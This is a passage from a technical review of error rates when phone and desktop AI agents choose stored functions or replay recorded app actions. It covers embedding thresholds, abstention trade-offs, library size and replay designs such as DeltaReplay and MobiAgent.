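Merchant and colleagues say that most of the remaining errors involved a different machine or sensor, but they don't give a count. In one case, someone asked for tonnage readings from Chillers 6 and 9 in the first week of December 2020. The cache returned Chiller 6's percentage load for June 2020, a match the second model had scored at 0.97. The researchers think such errors can't be fixed while the cache relies only on semantic similarity. That seems right for the machine and the sensor, but less so for the date. The cache's component for comparing time periods couldn't parse dates like "June 2020" and treated such questions as if time didn't matter. A better date parser might have prevented this match.

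Any change in a request's details can make an answer from this cache wrong, but a stored function can take the new details as parameters. The chiller result therefore applies most directly to functions with details built in, such as a saved order for last week's shopping.

### Two requests in one sentence

"Turn off the lights" needs one function, and "turn off the lights and lock the door" needs two. The agent gives the second request a single embedding, picks the closest function and runs it. At best it performs one of the two actions, and the user may wrongly believe that the door is locked.

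Running the two closest functions would work only if the right two came out on top. Whether a single embedding can manage this for every combination is a question that researchers have studied mathematically. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a minimum for the length of the embedding:

$$d \geq \frac{\ln \binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

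Here *d* is how many numbers each embedding contains, *n* is the number of stored items, *k* is how many of them a request needs, and 2γ is the gap in score between the right items and the rest. The top of the fraction counts the possible combinations. Each combination needs its own request embedding, the gap means these embeddings must be far enough apart, and a space with few dimensions can fit only a limited number of them.

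For a small library, the minimum number of dimensions is low. With γ at 0.1, returning every possible pair from 100 functions takes at least 4. This is only a lower limit, and when Weller and colleagues let a computer place the points freely, 100 items took more than 18. But Adeola's small model has 320 dimensions, and the one in the chiller study has 1,024.

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) show in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that if each request has at most *k* right answers, 2*k* + 1 dimensions can be enough to separate right from wrong. Requests with one right answer therefore need three dimensions, and requests with two need five. The gaps in score may then be minute, but the number of dimensions needed for comfortable gaps grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. A few dozen functions with one purpose each are nothing like the tasks constructed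 in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026), for which the required dimension grows exponentially.

So the embeddings have enough dimensions, yet real models still fail on small collections. Weller and colleagues built a test with 46 short texts, each listing things that one person likes. Every query asks who likes a certain thing and has exactly two right answers. Twelve dimensions are enough to solve the test, but even the best embedding model's top two results included less than 60% of the right answers.

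Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, trace the problem to the step that embeds the query. On nearly all of the 20 datasets they tested, the stored embeddings would have allowed at least 95% of right answers to rank at the top if each query had been embedded in the right place. Actual models rarely reached 50%. On a larger version of the test about likes, a model with extra training got every training query right but found only 7% of the right answers for new queries. The researchers also prove that some tasks have a simple solution that a broad class of training methods can't find in a reasonable time. They designed those tasks to be hard, so the proof doesn't show that assistant commands are hard.

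This work gives little reason to worry about requests with one right function, because the 46 texts list dozens of unrelated likes, while a function usually does one thing. The results are more worrying for double requests, which may combine any two functions. An agent could avoid the problem by splitting the sentence at "and" before it computes any embeddings, but it would have to keep requests like "order bread and butter" whole.

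### Requests just outside the library

Suppose the library has a function that sets reminders but none that makes payments. The reminder function is a good match for "Remind me to pay the rent", but no stored function can handle "pay the rent", even though all its words appear in the first request. If the agent responds to the second request by setting a reminder, the user may think the rent is being paid.

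When no stored function is right for a request, only the threshold can stop the agent from running one. The threshold can fail, and how often assistants run a function anyway varies widely between tests.

### When no threshold can work

Let *s*(*q*, *f*) be the similarity between a request *q* and a stored function *f*. Let *q*⁺ be a request that *f* fulfils and *q*⁻ one that it doesn't. Then:

$$\text{if } s(q^-, f) \geq s(q^+, f), \text{ then for every } \tau: \quad s(q^+, f) \geq \tau \;\Rightarrow\; s(q^-, f) \geq \tau$$

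If the wrong request scores at least as high as the right one, any threshold that accepts the right one also accepts the wrong one, as happened with the two grocery requests. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about semantic caches, where attackers can create such pairs on purpose.

A threshold cannot fully separate correct from incorrect matches if their scores overlap. *vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared these scores in 45,000 samples from a classification task and found heavy overlap. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) tested different thresholds on short search queries. At 0.80, the cache reused answers for 85.6% of queries, with an error rate of 34.3%. At 0.99, the error rate fell to 1.37%, but reuse fell to 10.9%. Longer chatbot prompts gave a better trade-off at 0.99, with 36.1% reuse and 2.68% errors.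 Spoken commands are short, so their results may be closer to those for search queries.

A threshold is still worth having, because it stops requests that resemble nothing in the library.

### Ways around the overlap

Setting a separate threshold for each function solves part of the problem. Suppose correct matches to one function score at least 0.70 and wrong matches at most 0.60, while for another function correct matches score at least 0.95 and wrong ones at most 0.80. No single threshold works for both functions, but thresholds of 0.65 for the first and 0.90 for the second would make no mistakes. This works only if, within each function, every correct match scores higher than every wrong one. Otherwise, any threshold low enough to accept all the correct matches also accepts a wrong one.

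Schroeder and colleagues built a cache that learns a threshold for each stored entry. When a match is uncertain, the cache gets a fresh answer from a language model and checks whether the stored one agrees. They report up to 12.5 times as many reuses as with other methods. In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, however, learned thresholds kept errors below 1% but allowed reuse for less than 4% of queries on all three datasets. One likely reason is that a threshold takes many observations to learn, and varied queries rarely return to the same entry. Learned thresholds should work better for a small library, because people use the same functions repeatedly. But an agent without access to a large model would have to learn from the user's corrections, which come only after it has made a mistake.

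A better embedding can put the scores in the right order, and then the argument no longer applies. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes how extra training on examples written by a language model makes embedding models more robust to negation. Adeola's extra training raised the share of cases in which the faithful rewrite came first from 0.4% to 29%, so the model still ranked the texts wrongly most of the time. The training also lowered the model's precision at finding texts with the same content, from 99% to 88% on another collection of rewritten texts.

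Cao reweights the numbers in the embedding without changing the model. For each position *k*, Cao calculates how much more it adds to the similarity of paraphrases than to the similarity of negated pairs, and averages this difference over a set of examples to get *v*ₖ. The position's weight is proportional to *e*^(*a·v*ₖ), where *a* sets the strength of the effect. The weights improved the detection of negation, but Cao recommends them only for tasks where negation matters, and the original embedding for everything else. An agent needs to account for both topic and negation, so it might have to compute similarity scores with and without the weights.

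Switching to a stronger model is less reliable. When Frias put the best-performing model into the production guard, it did no better than chance on new texts, because the reversals again shared more words with the originals than the faithful rewrites did.

The remaining option is to use information other than the two embeddings. This can succeed where better matching can't because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, an embedding compresses a text and no later calculation can restore what the compression removed. If two requests had identical embeddings, every rule based on embeddings alone would have to treat them alike. But the agent still has the original words, so it can check whether the request contains "cancel" or "don't", or compare the machine number, the room and the date directly. A model's internal activations are another source of information. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic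 Relations?* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could identify opposites almost perfectly from the activations of a Llama model, even though the final similarity scores did not reflect the distinction.

Some requests don't contain enough information to identify the right function. For example, "Turn it off" could refer to the oven or the radio. To choose between them, the agent needs to know which devices are on, what the user did last or what is on the screen. If it doesn't know, it has to ask.

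## How often is the wrong function chosen?

Published error rates for choosing a stored function range from zero to about 80%. Much of that spread comes from how the tests are designed. A test makes an agent look safer than it is if it counts a match as correct when only the topic is right, or if it leaves out all requests that the library can't fulfil. Error rates also depend heavily on how similar the functions are.

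### The thesis's 100 requests

Tzachristas tested the phone design with the sample library of fifteen functions and 100 requests that ChatGPT wrote to resemble real ones. Three models sorted the requests: BERT, an older Google model often used for classification, and two small generative models, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion). Tzachristas reports success for all three.

The models had to sort each request into a use case, such as "Smart Home Automation" or "Travel Planning". Each use case in the library has exactly one function but covers much more than that function can do. For example, the only smart-home function is `ADJUST_THERMOSTAT_IF_COLD`. The request "Activate the security alarm when I leave the house" belongs under smart home, so putting it there counts as correct, but an agent that then ran the function would adjust the heating and leave the alarm off.

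Eight of the 100 requests concern devices in the home. Only one clearly fits the thermostat function, a request to turn on the heater when the outside temperature drops below 18 degrees. A request about air conditioning in hot weather is borderline, and the other six involve sprinklers, lights, a garage door, the alarm and an oven. Another eight are general questions with no matching function, including the weather forecast, Apple's share price, directions to the nearest hospital and "How do I make a mojito?" The mojito question might count as meal planning, but `PLAN_MEALS` expects a type of diet and some nutrient goals. An agent with this library should therefore decline about 14 of the 100 requests. Because none of the fifteen use cases is for requests that fit nowhere, even a model that sorts every request sensibly could run the wrong function for about one in seven.

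The wording may also have made the test easier. ChatGPT's "Analyze home price trends in downtown Chicago over the last year" is close to the function's own description, which begins "Analyze real estate market trends". Kolluru and Sportsman (2026), in *Comparative Approaches to Agent Retrieval over Large Skill Libraries*, measured how much such overlap helps. They searched a library of 690 "skills", written instructions that an agent loads when a task needs them, using both keywords and embeddings. The search placed the right skill in the top five for 94.6% of the 37 queries they wrote while reading the descriptions, but for 73.5% of the 117 queries that another team worded to avoid overlap. Searching by keywords alone also scored 94.6% on the first set, but fell to 50.4% on the second.

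Tzachristas concedes that the experiment "does not constitute a solid proof" of the method. It does suggest that a model small enough for a phone can recognise what a request is about, but deciding whether a particular function will do what the user wants is harder.

### Basu's tests of personal agents

*Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (Basu, 2026) examines agents that save their tool calls and reuse them when a similar request comes in. It reports a cosine similarity of 0.91 between "check email" and "send email", but only about 0.65 between "Check NVDA price" and "What's NVDA trading at?"

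Basu prefers SetFit, a method for training a small classifier from very few examples. It adjusts a ready-made embedding model on pairs of labelled requests, so that requests of the same class move closer together and requests of different classes move apart. A simple classifier then learns to predict the class from the adjusted embedding. With eight examples per class, Basu needed 160 labelled requests for a 20-class task. The English model has 22 million parameters and takes 2.4 milliseconds per request on an ordinary processor.

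Basu tested SetFit on four datasets:

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Test requests | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASSIVE (subset) | Voice-assistant commands | 8 | 1,102 | 91.1% |
| CLINC150 | Requests on varied topics | 150 | 4,500 | 85.9% |
| BANKING77 | Questions to a bank | 77 | 3,080 | 77.9% |
| NyayaBench v2 | Requests to personal agents and smart homes | 20 | 1,193 | 55.3% |

The differences in accuracy here have little to do with the number of classes. SetFit did better with 150 classes than with 77, because the 77 banking classes are so alike. For example, one concerns a card's arrival and another its estimated delivery. Basu built NyayaBench from voice-assistant logs, smart-home commands and similar material, and grouped 528 kinds of request into 20 classes, so each class contains very different requests and neighbouring classes overlap.

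NyayaBench is the closest of the four to the requests that an on-device agent would receive, and Basu also used it to test simpler methods. A similarity threshold of 0.70 matched 16.9% of requests, and 83.1% of those matches were right. Raising the threshold to 0.85 discarded two thirds of the matches but raised the share that were right only to 84.8%. Clustering, which sorts embeddings into 20 groups and treats each group as one kind of request, handled nearly every request but was right only 49.1% of the time. SetFit did modestly better at 55.3%, and doubling the examples to 16 per class raised that to 62.6%.

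Basu also tried template hashing, which replaces names and other details with placeholders and looks up the resulting pattern. It matched 69.3% of requests, but only 48.1% of those matches were right, so about half would have run the wrong tool sequence. Basu attributes the errors to verbs, since "Check email from Alice" and "Send email to Alice" produce similar templates.

SetFit has trouble with verbs too. Basu tested it on requests chosen because they mix two intents, and it was right only 40% to 50% of the time. It classified "Send the weather report to John" as a request to look up the weather. Basu expects that adding such pairs to the training examples will solve this. Retraining takes about 30 seconds, but someone has to think of the pairs first.

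Accuracy also varied between kinds of request. On NyayaBench, SetFit recognised 86.3% of requests to control the home, 73.2% of requests to send something, 65.1% of orders and only 15.7% of requests to set a schedule. These figures don't measure how many other requests SetFit mistook for orders, which someone with a shopping function would want to know.

Users who don't speak English would get worse results. Basu trained a multilingual version on English examples alone and tested it in 30 other languages, where its accuracy averaged 37.7%. It reached 52% in Chinese but only 12.5% in Tamil.

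### What the agent gains by declining

All of these accuracies improve if the agent may abstain, which means that it runs nothing and instead asks, declines or passes the request on. Coverage is the share of requests that it still handles itself. Basu set thresholds on SetFit's confidence in its chosen class and measured both coverage and errors:

| Dataset | Confidence threshold | Coverage | Wrong among handled requests |
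|---|---|---|---|
| MASSIVE | None | 100% | 7.6% |
| MASSIVE | 0.25 | 88.0% | 4.6% |
| MASSIVE | 0.35 | 58.5% | 1.4% |
| MASSIVE | 0.60 | 3.4% | 0% |
| NyayaBench v2 | None | 100% | 44.3% |
| NyayaBench v2 | 0.15 | 42.5% | 30.3% |
| NyayaBench v2 | 0.20 | 16.4% | 15.2% |
| NyayaBench v2 | 0.30 | 3.2% | 0% |

Abstention works fairly well on the easy dataset. With a threshold of 0.25, SetFit declined 132 of the 1,102 requests, of which it would have classified about 39 wrongly and about 93 correctly. Users would have had to rephrase those 93 requests or wait for a slower model, which seems acceptable if some of the 39 mistakes would have been serious.

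The harder dataset offers no comfortable setting. SetFit has to decline five requests in six before its error rate falls to 15%, and half of those it declines would have been right. The zeros in the table are weak evidence, because they rest on 37 requests for MASSIVE and nine for NyayaBench. With nine right answers out of nine, the true error rate could still be as high as 28%. (Basu also describes ways to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee on the error rate.)

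### Doubts about the figures

Basu labelled NyayaBench alone, so nobody knows how often a second person would have chosen different classes. The classes are also broader than functions. "Find a recipe", "get directions" and "recommend a movie" belong to the class for web searches, so an agent with a separate function for each could get the class right and still run the wrong function. Basu did not run the tool calls, and acknowledges that the gap between a wrong class and a wrong action in a working agent has not been measured.

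The paper's results for NyayaBench are also inconsistent. SetFit's accuracy is 55.3% in the main results, 52.4% in a comparison of ways to define the classes, and 21.6% in a test of an extra training step. The 52.4% comes from a single run, so it could differ from the main result by chance. Chance can't explain the 21.6%, which is an average of five runs with the same number of classes and examples as the main result. Random guessing among 20 classes would be right about 5% of the time, although Basu describes 21.6% as essentially random. The abstention results, which use only 280 of the test requests, start from 55.7%, close to the two higher figures. If 21.6% were the true accuracy, nearly four in five matches would be wrong without abstention.

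The reported confidence scores also appear inconsistent. According to Basu, SetFit's scores on MASSIVE cluster near 1 even when the answer is wrong. But a threshold of 0.60 let through only 3.4% of requests, so nearly all scores must have been below 0.60. Unless these statements refer to different scores, one of them is mistaken. The trade-off between coverage and errors is believable, but the thresholds aren't reliable enough for a designer to copy.

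The comparison with language models is weaker still. Basu tested one open model with 20 billion parameters, which got 68.8% on MASSIVE without any examples. Basu's figures of about 75% and 79% for the same model with a few examples are estimates extrapolated from gains in other research. A small open model already represented language models poorly in early 2026, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the result is little evidence of how a good current model would do. BERT reached 97.3% on MASSIVE after Basu trained it on all 4,283 available examples, so plenty of labelled data can also make a large difference.

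### Requests that no function can fulfil

Every request in Basu's abstention tests belongs to one of the classes, so the 4.6% figure doesn't include mistakes on requests that match no stored function. The thesis's test also left these out.

Basu tested SetFit on CLINC150, which includes 1,000 requests that fit none of its 150 classes. SetFit's F1 score for spotting these requests was 0.735. F1 combines precision (the share of SetFit's rejections that were right) with recall (the share of the 1,000 requests that it rejected). If precision and recall were equal, SetFit would have wrongly assigned a class to about 265 of the 1,000 requests.

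One way to reject such requests is to add a "none of these" class. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) argues that this gets less accurate as the number of classes grows. It proposes learning which regions of the embedding space the known requests occupy, rejecting any request that falls outside them, and then sorting the rest into the known classes.

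Language models choose the wrong function less often on some tests than on others. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) tested three models, trained on different data, on 240 requests each for which no function should be called. The models called one anyway 6, 11 and 17 times, or for 2.5% to 7% of requests. In every case, the function's name or parameters overlapped with the request. For example, one model called `lawsuit_search` when asked to "Find out about traffic laws in Texas".

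Small models can do far worse when given only instructions. *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (2026) tested ten of them on requests from operators of cloud systems. These included 195 invalid requests, such as one for utilisation both below 40% and above 80%. With instructions alone, the models rejected between 0% and 80% of the invalid requests, and only three rejected more than 60%. Adding worked examples and step-by-step reasoning helped all ten, and the four strongest then rejected almost all invalid requests. However, the reasoning also made most of the weaker models refuse more valid requests. A common failure was to act on the readable part of a request and silently drop the rest, as the grocery agent did with the word "cancel". Cloud requests are very different from grocery orders, but models of this size are the ones that fit on a phone.

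More capable models aren't necessarily better at avoiding unneeded skills. *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu et al., 2026) tested six large models on 53 tasks that shared a topic with a skill but did not need it. The models differed on only nine tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each used the skill unnecessarily in seven of them. In the main test, where the skill was relevant, the same two models opened it about 97% of the time under one of the two agent programs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so only 32% of the time. The two leading models may succeed partly because they tend to use whatever is in the library, which reduces missed matches but makes unwanted ones more likely.

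A skill that doesn't fit can also make a capable agent worse. *EconSkills*, a 2026 test of agents that look up economic data on the web, included 210 tasks with no directly matching skill in the library. The agent completed 35 of them without skills, 30 when given the five closest skills, and 14 when given the whole library. The agent tried each task only once, so the difference between 35 and 30 could be chance. Even so, this agent could ignore a bad suggestion, which an agent that runs the closest stored function can't do.

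### Larger libraries and closer functions

A larger library gives the right function more competitors, and *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) contains a proof that this must eventually cost accuracy. Suppose the right function has score *s*, and each of the *N* − 1 others independently has a probability *F*(*s*) of scoring lower. The right function comes top only if all the others score lower:

$$P(\text{right function wins}) = F(s)^{N-1}$$

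If a wrong function has any chance of ranking above the right one, *F*(*s*) is less than 1, and each function added to the library lowers the probability that the right one is chosen. If that chance is one in a thousand for each wrong function, the right function is chosen 98.6% of the time in a library of 15, 90.6% in a library of 100 and 50.2% in a library of 690.

In *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026), an embedding search over 121 tools put the right one in the top three 97.1% of the time, but an agent that runs the top match needs the right one in first place. The study's average reciprocal rank, which gives 1 for first place and ½ for second, was 0.91, which implies that the right tool came first roughly 85% of the time. In the library of 690 skills, Kolluru and Sportsman found that the right skill came first for 50.4% of queries. When users described a symptom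 instead of naming what they needed, the top five included the right skill only 62.8% of the time.

Language models that read the whole list of tools also become less accurate as the list grows. In *HumanMCP* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right tool 98.4% of the time from a list of 10 and 88.2% from a list of 100. The decline continues in collections far larger than a phone would hold. In *ToolSearcher* (2026), every method's F1 score fell when the number of tools rose from 4,000 to 8,000, and fell again at 16,000.

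The formula assumes that wrong functions score independently. In practice, most errors come from a few functions that closely resemble the right one. Xiaoxiao Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, separated the effect of library size from that of similar skills, using artificial libraries and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. With a mixed library, accuracy stayed above 90% up to 20 skills and fell to about 20% at 200. When every skill was distinct, both models chose correctly every time from 20 skills. Giving each skill one competitor with a similar description, such as computing an average instead of a sum, lowered accuracy by 7 to 30 percentage points. Two competitors lowered it by 17 to 63 points. With ten skills and two competitors for each, GPT-4o was right 70% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 37%.

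The 20% figure probably overstates the error rate a typical user would see. Li's 200 skills consisted of five variants of each of 40 kinds of task, so choosing a close variant counted as an error even if it would have done much the same thing. The experiment with competitors is more informative because choosing a competitor always gave a wrong result. It also suggests an easy remedy, which is to emphasise what is unique about each function in its description.

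Han and colleagues found a different pattern with newer models. They placed the right skill among up to 29 others, and performance fell mostly between one skill and ten, with little change after that. Nearly all of the additional failures were missed matches. The models chose a wrong skill in at most a few percent of runs, mainly when descriptions were broad and overlapped. However, Han and colleagues picked the other skills at random, so few were similar to the right one, and the models they tested run in data centres. A phone that relies on a small model or on embeddings may not get the same results.

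*Outcome-Aware Tool Selection for Semantic Routers* (2026) includes queries from a public test set for which embeddings narrowly favored the wrong tool. "Discount codes for booking hotels or flights?" should have gone to a tool for discounts. It went to a travel tool, whose description mentions a "discounted hotel", by 0.64 to 0.59. A request for amusing memes went to a tool offering "creative inspiration", by 0.35 to 0.29. Such small margins can help flag errors. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) compared a model's internal representation of each request with those of the available tools. Given one wrong call and one right call, the wrong call had the smaller gap between its two closest tools 74% to 79% of the time. This gives some support to Hassil's rule of refusing commands with two close interpretations, though such a rule would still miss many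 errors.

### Errors per day

A user experiences these rates as a number of mistakes per week or month. For *N* requests a day, coverage *c* and error rate *e*, the expected number of wrong matches a day is *N* × *c* × *e*. Basu assumes 50 requests a day when estimating costs. With the MASSIVE results at a threshold of 0.25, this gives:

$$50 \times 0.88 \times 0.046 \approx 2.0$$

Suppose that 5% of wrong matches trigger an irreversible action, meaning one that the user can't fully undo, or can undo only at real cost. The agent would then take an unwanted irreversible action about once every ten days. The same calculation for other rows of Basu's results gives:

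| Dataset and threshold | Wrong matches a day | Time between irreversible mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| MASSIVE, none | 3.8 | 5 days |
| MASSIVE, 0.25 | 2.0 | 10 days |
| MASSIVE, 0.35 | 0.4 | 7 weeks |
| NyayaBench v2, none | 22 | Less than a day |
| NyayaBench v2, 0.20 | 1.2 | 16 days |

The last row has a much higher error rate than the second but looks better because the agent handles only eight requests a day and passes on the other 42.

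The 5% is an assumption, and the right figure depends on the library. It would be near zero for an agent that only plays music and reads out the weather. With the thesis's sample library, much more than 5% of wrong matches could change things outside the phone, although users could reverse many of those changes.

The mistakes would be unevenly spread, because a matcher like SetFit gives the same answer to the same words every time and people tend to repeat themselves. Someone whose usual phrases work may go months without a wrong match, while someone else may get the same one every morning until they change their wording. Out-of-library requests would raise the total for both. If five of the 50 daily requests had no matching function and the agent still ran a function for a quarter of them, that alone would cause more than one wrong match a day.

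## What if the function is right but the details are wrong?

In most of the error rates above, a request counts as correct if the agent picks the right function, even if it then uses the wrong contact, amount or date. The agent may reuse a value from an earlier run or match a name in the request to the wrong person or thing.

### Recording a task and replaying it

The functions in Tzachristas's library have named parameters, which specify the details the agent must fill in for each request. Many phone agents have no such parameters. They operate apps as a person would, by tapping, typing and swiping, because this works even with apps that offer no API. After a success, they save the run and repeat it when a similar request arrives. The saved run serves as the stored function, but it may not mark which steps contain the user's details.

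Suppose the user says "Text Mary that dinner is at 7". The agent opens the messaging app, taps "Start chat", taps "Mary", types "Dinner is at 7" and taps "Send". For each step it records the screen, the action and any typed text. The next day the user says "Text John that dinner is at 8". Embeddings capture such small differences in wording poorly, so the agent may find the recorded run and repeat it, sending Mary the old message again and sending nothing to John.

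*EchoPath* (2026) describes a desktop agent that keeps a more detailed record, with the screen before and after each action, the action's parameters and any error message. The agent keeps failed runs for diagnosis but does not replay them by default, and it accepts a run for replay only after a separate check of the result. This keeps many mistakes out of the memory, but it doesn't solve the problem with Mary and John, because yesterday's run succeeded.

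*AppCopilot* (Fan, Dang and colleagues, 2025), a phone agent, uses the simplest kind of replay. A language model compares the new request with earlier ones, considering both the operation and its target. If it finds an equivalent request, AppCopilot repeats the recorded actions in their original order without analysing the screen. In a preliminary test with stable layouts and fixed tasks, this reduced the time taken by 40% to 60%.

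Fan and colleagues describe no way to replace a value during replay, so AppCopilot depends on the language model to reject requests with different details. A strict model would prevent the second text to Mary, but AppCopilot could then reuse a stored function only when a request is repeated exactly. Even an exact repeat can go wrong, because replaying a recorded run of "Book a table for tomorrow" on a later day taps the old date.

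### Replay, replace or discard

A better approach is to decide separately about each step. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaReplay*, a study from Tsinghua University, give an agent three options, which they call routes. It can replay the recorded step, replace the old values in it, or discard it and let a language model choose the next action. The dinner messages would go roughly like this:

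| Recorded step | What DeltaReplay does for the new request | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Open the messaging app | Opens it | Replay |
| Tap "Start chat" | Finds the button on the current screen and taps it | Replay |
| Tap "Mary" | Looks for "John" and taps that | Replace |
| Type "Dinner is at 7" | Types "Dinner is at 8" | Replace |
| Tap "Send" | Taps it | Replay |
| None, because a pop-up has appeared | Lets the language model deal with it | Discard |

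Before replaying a step, DeltaReplay compares the visible text and layout of the current screen with those of the recorded one. It then searches for the element with the same role as the recorded one, so a button can move without causing a failure.

Next, DeltaReplay finds old values and their replacements using simple rules, without a language model. Typed text counts as an old value unless it appears in both requests. A tap counts if the element's label contains a word or number that is in the old request but not the new one. To find the replacements, DeltaReplay lines up the two requests word by word, which pairs "Mary" with "John" and "7" with "8".

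If the current screen matches no point in the record, a language model picks one of up to eight recorded steps or rejects them all. DeltaReplay also hands over to the language model when it can't find a replacement, when several elements have the new label (such as two labeled "John"), or when the request only implies a value, as with "tomorrow".

One weakness of this design is that DeltaReplay can tap "Send" without consulting a model, because the button's label contains no old value. The screen comparison would probably not detect a wrong recipient either. It has to accept a chat with John as similar enough to the recorded chat with Mary, so it would also accept a chat with someone else. Bai and colleagues recommend that agents in real use confirm sensitive actions with the user.

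### What the DeltaReplay tests found

The main test used AndroidWorld, a set of 116 kinds of phone task, with 42 successful runs in memory. For 22 tasks, the memory held a run of the same kind of task with different parameters. The results for these 22 tasks show how much depends on what an agent does with the record:

| Use of the record | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Replay it verbatim | 9.1% (2 of 22) |
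| Replay steps and replace values, with no screen check and no way to discard | 45.5% (10) |
| Ignore it | 63.6% (14) |
| Add similar records to the language model's prompt | 77.3% (17) |
| Add notes on what recorded actions do to the prompt (GUI-explorer) | 86.4% (19) |
| Choose a route for each step (DeltaReplay) | 86.4% (19) |

Verbatim replay was bound to do badly, because a run that enters the old name can't complete a task that asks for a new one. It also repeated taps without checking the screen, so some failures may have come from elements that had moved. The second row is more informative, because there an agent that replaced old values but could never discard a step did worse than one with no memory.

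DeltaReplay solved no more of these tasks than GUI-explorer, an existing method that Bai and colleagues adapted for the comparison. GUI-explorer still calls a language model for every action, and the model receives the new request each time, so it should be less likely to reuse an old value. DeltaReplay was faster, taking 12.6 seconds per step compared with 15.9 for GUI-explorer.

Records that don't fit the task can also do harm. For 48 tasks, the memory held only runs of other tasks in the same app. The agent solved 39.6% of them without memory but only 25.0% with similar records in its prompt. For another 26 tasks, whose apps had no records at all, success fell from 30.8% to 11.5%. The method had no similarity threshold, so it added the closest records at every step, even when none was relevant. DeltaReplay solved 41.7% and 34.6% of the tasks in the two groups. That is only one more task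 in each group than the agent solved without memory, which could be chance.

Qwen3.8-Flash, the language model that also ran inside the agents, judged success from screenshots. AndroidWorld's own programmed checks agreed with the model's verdicts in 91.5% of the 271 runs where the checks worked. At that rate, about two of the 22 verdicts in each row of the table could be wrong. This hardly matters for the gap between 2 and 19 tasks, but it matters more for the gap between 14 and 19. A larger comparison supports the smaller gap. Across all 42 tasks for which the memory held a task of the same kind, DeltaReplay solved eight that the agent without memory failed, and the reverse happened once.

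The DeltaReplay tests did not cover mistakes in finding the record. DeltaReplay looked up records by the benchmark's own task labels, which always identified whether a run came from the same kind of task. A phone has no such labels, so it would have to compare the user's words with past requests. Errors in that comparison would add to the errors in replay.

Bai and colleagues also had another language model, Claude Fable 5.1, assess individual steps. It judged 19 of 20 steps with replaced values to be correct. With so few steps, the true error rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about a quarter.

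### A report of 99% correct actions

*MobiAgent* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reports that more than 99% of replayed actions were correct in its test cases. That figure is not directly comparable with the 9.1% for verbatim replay, because it is a share of single actions rather than whole tasks. It also comes from a system designed to stop replaying when requests differ, whereas the 9.1% comes from a deliberately careless method tested only on tasks with changed details.

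MobiAgent stores its runs as a tree. Tasks in the same app often begin with the same actions and then diverge, so texting Mary and texting John share a branch until the agent has to pick a contact. At each step, an embedding model estimates whether the new request still belongs on the branch, and a second model can then compare the two requests directly. Zhang and colleagues trained both models on pairs of requests from recorded runs, labelled by whether they shared their first few actions. The models thus learn which differences in wording lead to different actions, which general-purpose embedding models don't learn.

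MobiAgent also checks the screen before it repeats a tap. If the content at that spot has changed, it drops the recorded action and calls the main model. This check protects against a rearranged contact list, but if Mary's name hasn't moved, only the trained models can prevent the agent from tapping it when the user wants John.

The mix of requests in the test also affects the result. When Zhang and colleagues spread requests evenly over an app's functions, MobiAgent replayed 30% to 60% of its actions. When 80% of the requests fell on 20% of the tasks, which they consider closer to real habits, it replayed 60% to 85%. Repeating a familiar task is easier than adapting one to a new contact, and the 99% figure includes both.

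A rate of 99% per action can still leave many tasks with an error. If each replayed action is right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the probability that all *n* actions in a task are right is:

$$P(\text{no wrong action}) = p^{n}$$

If each replayed action has a probability *p* of 0.99 of being right, the probability that ten are all right is about 0.90, so about one task in ten would contain a wrong action. Zhang and colleagues argue that a wrong action does not spoil the final result, because the next screen will look wrong and the agent will usually go back. That is convincing when the agent opens the wrong menu, but going back does not undo a message sent to the wrong person.

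DeltaReplay's rate per action was lower, at 84%. Claude Fable 5.1 judged 41 of the 49 replayed steps it could assess to be correct. Six of the eight errors had no effect, such as a tap on something outside the visible screen, and the other two were harmful. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they would count a tap without effect as an error, so the two rates are hard to compare.

### Reusing a value only when it matches exactly

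The Shanghai group's next system, MobiMem, has a stricter rule about details (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Training*). It uses templates to divide a task into fixed steps, such as opening the messaging app, and variable steps, such as choosing the recipient. It repeats a variable step only if the value is exactly the same as in an earlier run. For a second message to Mary, MobiMem can reuse the tap on "Mary", but for a message to John, it sends that step to the language model.

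This rule should stop MobiMem from reusing most old values, as long as the template labels the steps correctly. If a template marked choosing the recipient as a fixed step, MobiMem would reuse the old recipient. Over 454 tasks, MobiMem reused 77.3% of actions with templates written by people and 59.7% with templates written by a language model, mainly because people were better at keeping fixed and variable actions in separate steps.

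Without reuse, a model running on a phone's processor took 153 seconds per task on average, and reuse made tasks 1.6 to 9 times faster. Liu and colleagues say that a flagship smartphone already includes the replay mechanism. Their main results show how many actions MobiMem reused but not how many of those were wrong, which its users would most need to know.

### Checking the value after the action

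Most of these safeguards work before the agent acts. *Reuse, Rewrite, or Reject* (Bai, Zhang and Feng, October 2026) adds a check after it acts. (This Bai is not the lead author of *DeltaReplay*.) In the paper's example, the agent has a recorded run that sets a 10-minute timer, and the user asks for 15 minutes. The agent reuses the steps that open the timer and rewrites the one that enters the duration. It then reads the screen to confirm that the timer shows 15 minutes. If it doesn't, the agent blocks that step for the rest of the run and lets the language model take over.

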